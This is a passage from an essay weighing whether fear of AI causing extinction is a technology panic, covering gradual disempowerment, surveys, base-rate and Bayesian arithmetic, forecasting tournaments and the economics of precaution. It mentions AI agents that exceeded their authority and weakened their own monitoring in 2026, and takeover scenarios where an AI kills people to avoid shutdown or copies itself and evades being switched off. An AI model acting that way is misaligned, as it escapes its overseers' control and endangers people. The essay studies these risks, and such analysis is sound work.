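One kind of evidence is whether people become less alarmed when they get good news. Biologists became less alarmed about recombinant DNA, and the official rules loosened as reassuring results came in. Alarm about AI has grown as the systems have become more capable, and the incidents of 2026 gave people new reasons for it. But the technology's fame and news coverage grew at the same time, so the growing alarm fits both theories. A more informative test would be what happens to the alarm if several generations of much more capable systems cause no trouble.

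In another essay, Alexander imagines critics who say that this has already happened. In their account, safety advocates feared AI systems trained with 10²³ calculations, then 10²⁴, and now 10²⁵, though each turned out to be safe. He does not think this would justify dismissing the advocates. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that Alexander was telling people to ignore evidence even if the warnings had failed. The reader has a point, because anyone who predicted disaster at 10²³ was wrong and should be less confident about 10²⁵. People who said only that the danger would arrive at some unknown size have not been wrong, but their claim is so vague that it hardly counts as a prediction.

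Predictions that can fail are therefore another sign that an alarm responds to evidence. Not every prediction qualifies, though. Cavanagh notes Cohen's observation that campaigners in a moral panic often predict that the problem will get worse, which wins them support and protects them from criticism if their own measures don't work. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky named a date for nanotechnology and was wrong. Norbert Wiener's warning about badly chosen goals would also look much weaker now if capable AI agents had always stayed within their instructions. In 2026 some of them didn't, which supports his account of how things go wrong, but not the claim that everyone will die.

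Expert scrutiny, in which people who would like to find a mistake can examine the evidence, also helps to distinguish the two views. An expert's endorsement is not enough, because Cohen's description of a moral panic includes "socially accredited experts" who announce diagnoses and solutions, and Fredric Wertham was one of them. Teller's fear did not last long once Hans Bethe examined it, while the fear of New York's wires held up well under scrutiny. The AI alarm has not collapsed despite many hostile and qualified critics, including Andrew Ng and LeCun, who remain unconvinced. It has done better than the alarm over comic books, but partly because nobody has a calculation that could settle it.

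The evidence so far suggests that habits and incentives affect how loud the AI alarm is and how far it spreads, but not that they would have produced the same alarm about a harmless technology.

Even a complete explanation of why people fear AI would not show that they are wrong. Thomas Edison had a commercial motive for warning about alternating-current wires, but that did not make his warnings wrong. Likewise, AI companies have a financial motive to play down the danger, but that doesn't show the danger is real.

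Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, learned this from the alarm that Cavanagh studied. He had spent a decade arguing that one social menace after another was "vastly overblown", and he began a book to show that the same was true of child pornography on the Internet. This alarm had a folk devil, excited newspapers and energetic campaigners. But when Jenkins looked at what was online, he found that the problem was real and neglected. "I was wrong," he wrote, and he used the book to raise the alarm himself.

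## AI fears that fall between social harm and extinction

Habits and incentives may explain some fears of AI better than others, because people who say they are afraid of AI can mean very different things. For *What concerns people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 possible problems. They worried most about misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth. Secret use of AI, for instance to cheat on schoolwork, came 12th, and relationships with AI companions came 15th. Of the two items close to a loss of control, gradually handing over decisions to AI came seventh, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, came 13th. Many neighbouring items were too close to rank with confidence.

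Larger surveys also find widespread worry about social harm. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 69 per cent of Americans expected AI to be bad for personal privacy over the next ten years, 61 per cent for children's safety online, and 58 per cent for jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state.

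These fears resemble past ones. Americans once feared that comic books would harm children, and the Luddites broke textile machines in protest at losing their work. The harms people fear from AI companions or cheating are no larger in scale than those they feared from comics, so the objection about scale doesn't hold here, and the full record applies, including the alarms that proved right.

The record of technology panics applies much less directly to a sudden takeover, in which an AI system outmanoeuvres people and seizes control before they can respond. Nobody who feared comics or trains was describing anything like that, and earlier warnings about machines taking control are still untested. The social panics are evidence against a takeover only in that they suggest people are easily alarmed by new technology.

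Some warnings about AI belong to neither group, because they begin with lost jobs, false news and weakened institutions and end in catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes such a catastrophe. Her example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system told to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or to turn their bodies into paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

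She illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Forged videos and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Each of these problems seems survivable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot because they no longer trust what they read or who governs them, and countries preoccupied with their own crises drift into wars.

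Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or permanently ruining its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and the connections that spread the disruption also helped distribute vaccines. She explains in detail how society might collapse, but gives little reason to think survivors could never rebuild it.

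*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had argued, more modestly, that existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse through the social and political damage they do, even if they do not cause a catastrophe themselves.

### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower route that needs no trigger. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' reliance on human work may matter more, though it is less visible. Systems that need human work to function can't neglect people's basic needs for long. If AI does the work instead, that constraint disappears.

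People influence what the economy produces largely by spending their wages. About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. Firms that replace staff with AI, and let it make decisions faster than managers can check them, will tend to outcompete firms that don't. As wages shrink, so does people's influence. At first they might live well on investments or state benefits while their share of spending fell. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so many people couldn't afford necessities even in a booming economy.

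Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly consume most of the content that circulates, a harmful ideology could outlast the communities it damages. AI could also test new versions of a message faster than people learn to resist them.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily disregard them. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages might also find its citizens easier to disregard. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a population can revolt as a last resort. An automated security force would remove the possibility of refusal and make revolt much harder.

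These systems might not correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. Companies enriched by automation could meanwhile spend money to influence laws and public opinion.

This danger could arise without anyone plotting it, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked. The incidents of 2026, in which agents exceeded their authority, are therefore not examples of it, and preventing such misbehaviour would not remove the danger.

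The process could stop short of extinction and leave people comfortable but permanently powerless. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live and might lose all means of obtaining them. They also quote a much bolder forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result. If that happened, he thought the last people would probably die between 2040 and 2050.

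### An old complaint in reverse

Samuel Butler and R. Austin Freeman complained long ago that people were becoming dependent on machines. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that institutions will stop depending on people. Butler thought machines would treat us well because they would need us to feed and repair them, a protection Kulveit and colleagues expect us to lose.

Dependence on machines isn't dangerous in itself. People rely on power stations but can still replace whoever runs them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI taking over tasks becomes an existential concern only when people permanently lose the means to revise such arrangements.

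*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots, suggests that before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who work alongside AI. If these human-AI teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still employed to do it.

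The argument also requires AI to differ from earlier automation, which took over particular tasks and left other tasks for people to move to. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to supply that judgement too, and eventually to do nearly all mental work better than people. If they are wrong, people will keep earning wages and institutions will keep needing them, so most of the later steps won't follow.

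Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In their accounts, every reaction makes matters worse. But people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they used them, and he expects conflict over AI to slow, divert or reverse the process.

There are already signs of such opposition. In the Annenberg survey, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 per cent in early spring 2026 to 61 per cent that summer. But The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing.

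Kulveit and colleagues could answer that strikes and tax revolts work only while somebody needs the workers and the taxes. On their account, people have the most power to resist early, when there is least evidence of harm. So the disagreement is largely about whether people will react in time. This changes how to read past alarms about technology, because alarm is one way societies correct themselves. New Yorkers' fear of electric wires, for example, created pressure to put the wires underground.

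### How the record bears on the gradual route

The objection about scale does little to exempt these warnings from comparison with past technology panics. Someone who predicts a sudden AI takeover can reply that comics and bicycles never threatened anything of the kind. But a prediction of catastrophe through unemployment, propaganda and weakened democracy depends on several social-harm claims, and enough of them must be true for the catastrophe to happen this way.

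Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI will replace most human work, and a 20 per cent chance that people will permanently lose control if it does. Multiplying the two gives a 12 per cent chance of losing control this way. If she then learns about failed predictions of mass unemployment and halves her first figure, that chance falls to 6 per cent. Her estimate of a sudden takeover needn't change, because a takeover could happen without any job losses beforehand.

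The record can also raise her estimate, because it includes real social harms. Smoking was one, and the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Using money to gain such influence is one of the links in Kulveit and colleagues' chain. Oil states are an example of another. England's landed aristocrats are an example of a third, since they lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out rich. Their loss gives reason to doubt that owning shares will preserve people's influence in an AI economy.

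Americans have mixed views of recent technologies. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adults in early 2026, most said television (56 per cent) and the internet (65 per cent) had been good for society, but 53 per cent said social media had been bad for it. These opinions do not measure harm, but they are a reason not to count every worry about screens as a failed panic.

However, people could still vote, strike and earn a living while tobacco and social media were doing harm, and they eventually reduced smoking in many countries. These cases are good evidence that a profitable technology can do serious social harm for decades, but much weaker evidence that people could lose the ability to repair it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't rely on human work, so no past case can show whether people in one would lose that ability.

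Campaigners have a reason to stress social harms even if they fear extinction most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They conclude that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained action. Campaigners who stress these social harms may win more support, but they will be making the kind of claim to which the record of technology panics applies most directly.

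### Whether the public keeps the two kinds of claim apart

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

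Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

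The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
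| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, ratings for immediate harm would have been lower. Only one of the six relevant figures is negative, and that result narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in June.

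In the June experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones but rated their impact about equally. That is odd if existential harm includes everyone's death. Either ten points are too few to show the difference, or the public gives less weight to the size of the claimed harm than people who raise the objection about scale do.

Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together. Existential and immediate risks formed separate groups, which suggests that people see extinction as different in kind from bias or job loss, not just worse. Travis M. ran the same kind of analysis on his 16 concerns and found that one dominant factor accounted for about half of the variation, as people who worried about one problem tended to worry about all of them.

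The two findings are compatible, because some people may be more anxious about AI in general and still distinguish one danger from another. Travis M. also included only one or two items about losing control, too few to form a clear separate group. His result gives some support to the idea that the same tendency to fear underlies both kinds of alarm, at least among the public. Neither study shows why researchers first raised the alarm about extinction.

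The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, extinction warnings might still divert the attention of regulators and funders. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts one version of that argument, in which talk of extinction distracts by attracting hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction.

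Polls from 2026 suggest that many people take extinction seriously without making it a priority. In YouGov's survey, 41 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, but 79 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on children's development. When The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives.

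## How much the record of panics should lower the probability

Anyone who uses past panics as evidence against the AI warning has to decide roughly how far they lower the probability of extinction. That depends on whether the record of fears such as bicycle face and brain fever from elevators does not apply to extinction by AI, is weaker evidence than it would be about another fear of bicycles, or is equally strong evidence.

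She could get a number by counting past alarms or by estimating how often people raise an alarm about a harmless technology. The arithmetic is simple either way, but she has to supply the assumptions herself.

### Choosing which cases to count

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a 40-year-old customer who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Smokers reach that age less often than runners do, and he is both. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but there are few of them, and if it keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only him.

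Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A case belongs to many classes, and each class can give a different rate. Many consider the problem fatal to the view that a probability is a frequency. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that the rival views face versions of it too, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. He proposed treating every probability as conditional. The customer then has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and there is no unconditional chance for the insurer to discover. But Hájek conceded that this leaves open which chance to rely on.

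The warning about AI concerns a new technology, predicts extinction, comes partly from people who build the technology, and involves something that may become more capable than us. Each of these descriptions puts the warning in a different reference class. A sceptic and a believer can each choose a class, count its cases honestly, and get very different base rates.

### The rule of succession

Suppose someone settles on a class in which no alarm has come true so far. It would be rash to put the chance of the next one at zero, because it could be the first. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for such situations, the rule of succession. If k out of n past cases came true, the probability that the next one will is

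(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule adds two imaginary cases to the real ones, one that came true and one that did not. It follows from assuming that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases.

None of 50 technology panics (an invented round number) ended in human extinction, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/52, or about 2 per cent, that the next one will. Counting only the six extinction alarms, from atmospheric ignition to mirror life, gives 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. Only three of those six have had their conditions met, and counting only those three gives 1/5, or 20 per cent.

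None of these figures is an estimate of the risk from AI. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2, so a person who knew no history would have to give the next alarm an even chance of ending humanity. The smaller classes give higher figures because they contain less evidence to outweigh that starting assumption, not because extinction alarms have proved right more often.

A more sceptical person might begin by adding 100 imaginary cases, of which one came true. The table compares the two starting assumptions.

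| Past cases, none of which ended in extinction | All rates equally likely at the start | One in 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 50% | 1% |
| 3 tested extinction alarms | 20% | 0.97% |
| 6 extinction alarms | 12.5% | 0.94% |
| 50 technology panics | 1.9% | 0.67% |

For the same six alarms, changing the starting assumption cuts the estimate from 12.5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Someone who already thinks extinction is unlikely learns almost nothing from six cases.

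The figure for the 50 panics is also flawed because most of them never tested an extinction claim. Nobody had said, for example, that comic books would kill everyone. If such cases count, so do 1,000 harmless fads like the hula hoop, and adding them would reduce the estimate to about 0.1 per cent without providing any evidence about AI.

It is fair to count a social panic as right if the harm people feared came about. If ten of the 50 alarms had been right in that sense, again an invented number, the rule would give the next alarm of this kind an 11/52, or 21 per cent, chance of being right. That would be a sensible starting point for a claim about AI and children's schoolwork, but it is one for the claim about extinction only if social-harm alarms and extinction alarms are right about equally often.

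### Combining a wide class with a narrow one

The woman does not have to choose between many cases that are only loosely relevant and a few that are closely relevant. She can use the wide class to set her starting assumption and then adjust it for the narrow one. Suppose alarms about technology in general are right at a rate r, and she decides that this knowledge is worth m cases of the narrower kind. If k of n narrow cases came true, her estimate for the next one is

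(k + m × r)/(n + m)

m represents how similar she thinks the two classes are. If she thinks alarms are wrong equally often whatever people fear, m should be large, so that a few extinction alarms hardly change her mind. If she agrees with the objection about scale, m should be small.

Suppose r is 10 per cent. The narrow class consists of the three tested extinction alarms, none of which came true. With m at 100, her estimate is 10/103, or 9.7 per cent. With m at 10 it is 1/13, or 7.7 per cent, and with m at 2 it is 0.2/5, or 4 per cent.

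The more weight she gives to the difference in scale, the lower her estimate falls, which is usually the opposite of what people who raise the objection want. Setting aside the social panics, some of which were justified, leaves only the extinction alarms, all of which turned out to be wrong. There are too few of them to prove much, however.

### An alarm as a signal

Counting treats an alarm as one more entry in a list. The woman could instead treat it as a signal, like a smoke detector going off, and ask how much more often it sounds when there is a fire. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

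P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) / P(alarm)

P(danger) is her prior, meaning the probability she gave to the danger before she heard the alarm. P(alarm) covers both true and false alarms.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 technologies, 100, or 1 per cent, could kill everyone, and people raise an alarm about 90 of those 100. If they also raise an alarm about 90 per cent of the 9,900 harmless technologies, 8,910 alarms are false and only 90 of the 9,000 alarms are true. That is 1 per cent, so an alarm leaves the probability unchanged. If they raise an alarm about only 5 per cent of the harmless technologies, 495 alarms are false and 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15 per cent.

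This gives a way to put numbers on the three verdicts. Suppose that before she read any history, she thought 5 per cent of harmless technologies set off extinction alarms. Then she learns that 90 per cent set off an alarm of some kind, mostly about health or morals. Her new probability depends on how far she thinks this finding applies to extinction alarms. All the figures in the table are invented.

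| Verdict on the record | Share of harmless technologies that set off an extinction alarm | Probability of danger, given an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable | 5% | 15% |
| Weaker evidence | 30% | 3% |
| Equally strong evidence | 90% | 1% |

If someone starts with an estimate of 1 per cent and raises it because of warnings about AI, the record of panics can at most lead her to dismiss those warnings and return to 1 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 10 million therefore needs a separate reason for starting so low.

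The difference in scale therefore matters if harmless technologies set off alarms about extinction less often than alarms about social harm. They very probably do. Trains and comics set off alarms about social harm but not extinction, and thousands of other inventions, from the zip fastener to the refrigerator, were introduced without any prominent scientist predicting human extinction. An extinction alarm from prominent scientists is unusual enough to deserve attention.

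However, the rate again depends on the reference class, and AI is not much like everyday inventions such as the zip fastener. Extinction alarms are much more common among technologies that release new forms of energy or copy themselves. The colliders and gene splicing both caused such alarms without being dangerous in the way people feared. If half of all harmless technologies this powerful would cause an extinction alarm, the probability in the example rises only from 1 to 1.8 per cent.

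She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If her prior already reflects the arguments that persuaded the scientists, their alarm is new evidence only to the extent that it reflects things they know and she doesn't.

### A rarer outcome deserves a lower prior

The example gave every technology a 1 per cent chance of being able to kill everyone, which is far too high for a typical invention. If humanity had adopted 200 major technologies, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, it would have had only about a 13 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). With 1,000 technologies, the chance would have been less than one in 20,000.

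If the prior is one in 10,000 instead, an alarm that sounds for 90 per cent of dangerous technologies and 5 per cent of harmless ones still multiplies the odds by 18, but it raises the probability only to about 0.18 per cent. For a social harm with a prior of 20 per cent, a much less reliable alarm, which people raise in 90 per cent of harmful cases and 60 per cent of harmless ones, raises the probability to 27 per cent, about 150 times as high.

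So an alarm about extinction can be stronger evidence for its claim than an alarm about social harm, and the extinction claim can still be much less likely to be true. AI may deserve a higher prior probability of causing extinction than a typical invention, because developers are trying to build systems that can do everything people's minds can do, which no earlier machine could. How much higher depends on facts about AI that the history of bicycles doesn't help us estimate.

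### The forecasting tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated the chances of various disasters, debated them in teams and revised their estimates. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, about eight times lower. The tournament's definition of extinction included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

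Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded forecasters for guessing what other participants would say. Those who guessed well tended to give lower estimates of the risk. But superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. It suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would soon prove their forecasts for 2100 wrong.

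Figures like these can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5 per cent to one in 15 million after the organisers asked the question differently.

Base rates account for part of the gap between the two groups. Some of the tournament's teams defended low figures by pointing out that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. Those predictions reflected exaggerated hopes more than exaggerated fears, but people use their failure in the same way. Other teams argued that it would be extremely hard for an AI to track down every isolated tribe and island community, which is an objection to extinction but not to a loss of control.

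Doubts about whether human-level AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times as high.

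In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up to examine the disagreement more closely, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks, the median estimate was 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent in the worried group.

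The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Either class might be the right one, and counting more cases in each would not have settled which.

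Other disagreements had little to do with base rates. The worried participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, and the groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come mainly from ignorance of the other side's case.

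Much of the gap concerned timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried 40 per cent, to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population. But the sceptics did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until about 2450, while the worried expected this in 2045.

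### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

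The sceptics' estimates were low partly because they assumed AI would change as slowly as most things do. These results count against that assumption, but they don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as clean energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks. A base rate can also work well across many subjects even if it fails badly on the one changing fastest. Predicting that nothing would change beat the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen.

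Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel had since raised their forecasts of AI's impact by more than the experts had by spring 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their median date for artificial general intelligence is now 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

The sceptics said they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent if independent evaluators found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. Karger, the institute's research director, explained in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that they saw only about a 1 per cent chance of such a finding. The agents that weakened their own monitoring in 2026 did not demonstrate all of these abilities, but they did something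 closely related to evading shutdown.

More recent estimates also vary with the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, reports that in March 2026 users of the prediction website Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate of the chance of this by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

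### The probability at which precaution pays

A larger harm justifies action at a lower probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines expected loss as the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. A precaution is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. A measure that costs C and would certainly prevent a loss L is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above C/L.

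Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion. If it would prevent a social harm that would cost $100 billion, it pays only if the harm is more than 10 per cent likely. If it would prevent extinction, and we very crudely put the loss at $100 trillion, the threshold is 0.01 per cent.

The invented figures for the three verdicts were 15, 3 and 1 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the measure is worth taking only if the record of panics is inapplicable. With a threshold of 0.01 per cent, it is worth taking on every verdict, even if it has only a one in ten chance of working.

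But if the measure is a long halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion, the threshold for preventing extinction is back at 10 per cent, and it matters again how much the record should lower the probability. The more a precaution against extinction costs, the higher the probability must be after allowing for the record, so a cheap precaution can be justified even if the record lowers the probability a great deal.

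Many sceptics accept this reasoning. One participant in the 2023 follow-up said there should be "no difference in the policy response" whether the chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity is 1 per cent or 25 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, they gave AI the largest share.

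### Häggström's taxi

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and his two closest relatives towards a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5.

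Häggström thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has: nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly greater on both sides, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked his passengers.

The difference in stakes is less clear than he suggests. The threshold depends on the size of the benefit compared with the loss. If each person in the taxi has 40 years left to live, five minutes is about one part in 4 million of what they could lose, so a 1 per cent risk is some 40,000 times too high. AI might bring people far more than five minutes each. If it gave everyone the equivalent of an extra 1 per cent of their remaining lives, the same calculation would put the threshold near 1 per cent. But if developers could make AI safer by waiting a few years, the benefit of going ahead at once would be only what people would lose by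 the delay.

Häggström's point about consent does not depend on this calculation. A passenger may accept a risk that nobody else has a right to impose on him. But Häggström concedes that giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project, so he asks for democratic approval instead.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the benefits of AI their "Faust parameter", and has put his own at 2 per cent. He argues that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save us from them. Häggström thinks the true risk is already well above 10 per cent, and warns against accepting a new 2 per cent risk with each model. If the risks were independent, 35 releases at 2 per cent each would leave humanity with less than an even chance of survival.

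### Pascal's mugging and needless restraint

Multiplying a probability by a loss gives strange results when the probability is tiny. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying. The mugger then raises the reward until even a one in a quadrillion chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over.

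Häggström calculates that if GPT-5 had a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which he calls an awful lot for one product. But he will not say that this figure alone makes the release wrong, because decision theorists still disagree about such cases. Including future people, using Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶, would raise the expected toll to 10 billion. Häggström considers this an impractical detour, since the people alive now are reason enough to care.

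The AI warning resembles the mugging only if the case for acting on it depends almost entirely on the size of the harm. It would come fairly close at Ng's probability of one in 10 million, but not at 0.38 or 3 per cent. People act on much smaller risks than those when they wear seat belts on short drives, where the chance of a fatal crash is well below one in a million. The warning also comes with evidence that people can examine, while the mugger offers only his word.

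But anyone can make the mugger's argument. If a claim of extinction were enough to justify any precaution, people would have had to stop the colliders too, and anyone who later predicted extinction could demand the same. Past extinction alarms were false, which is a good reason to ask for evidence of a danger before multiplying its probability by the number of people alive.

Needless restraint can also lead to deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. If the difference is due to AI, slow progress would result in 1.15 million more deaths that year from these three diseases alone.

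The institute's panel also expected rapid progress to raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 2 to 10 per cent. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, the increase amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths, equal to the lives saved from the three diseases over about 56 years. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out every other benefit and harm of AI, and a policy of restraint might not produce the slower and safer world the experts had in mind. But it shows where a discount for past panics could change a decision. Someone who thought the panel's fears ten times too high would expect 6.4 million extra deaths, and slowing AI down would then cause more deaths than it prevented if the difference in deaths from disease lasted six years.
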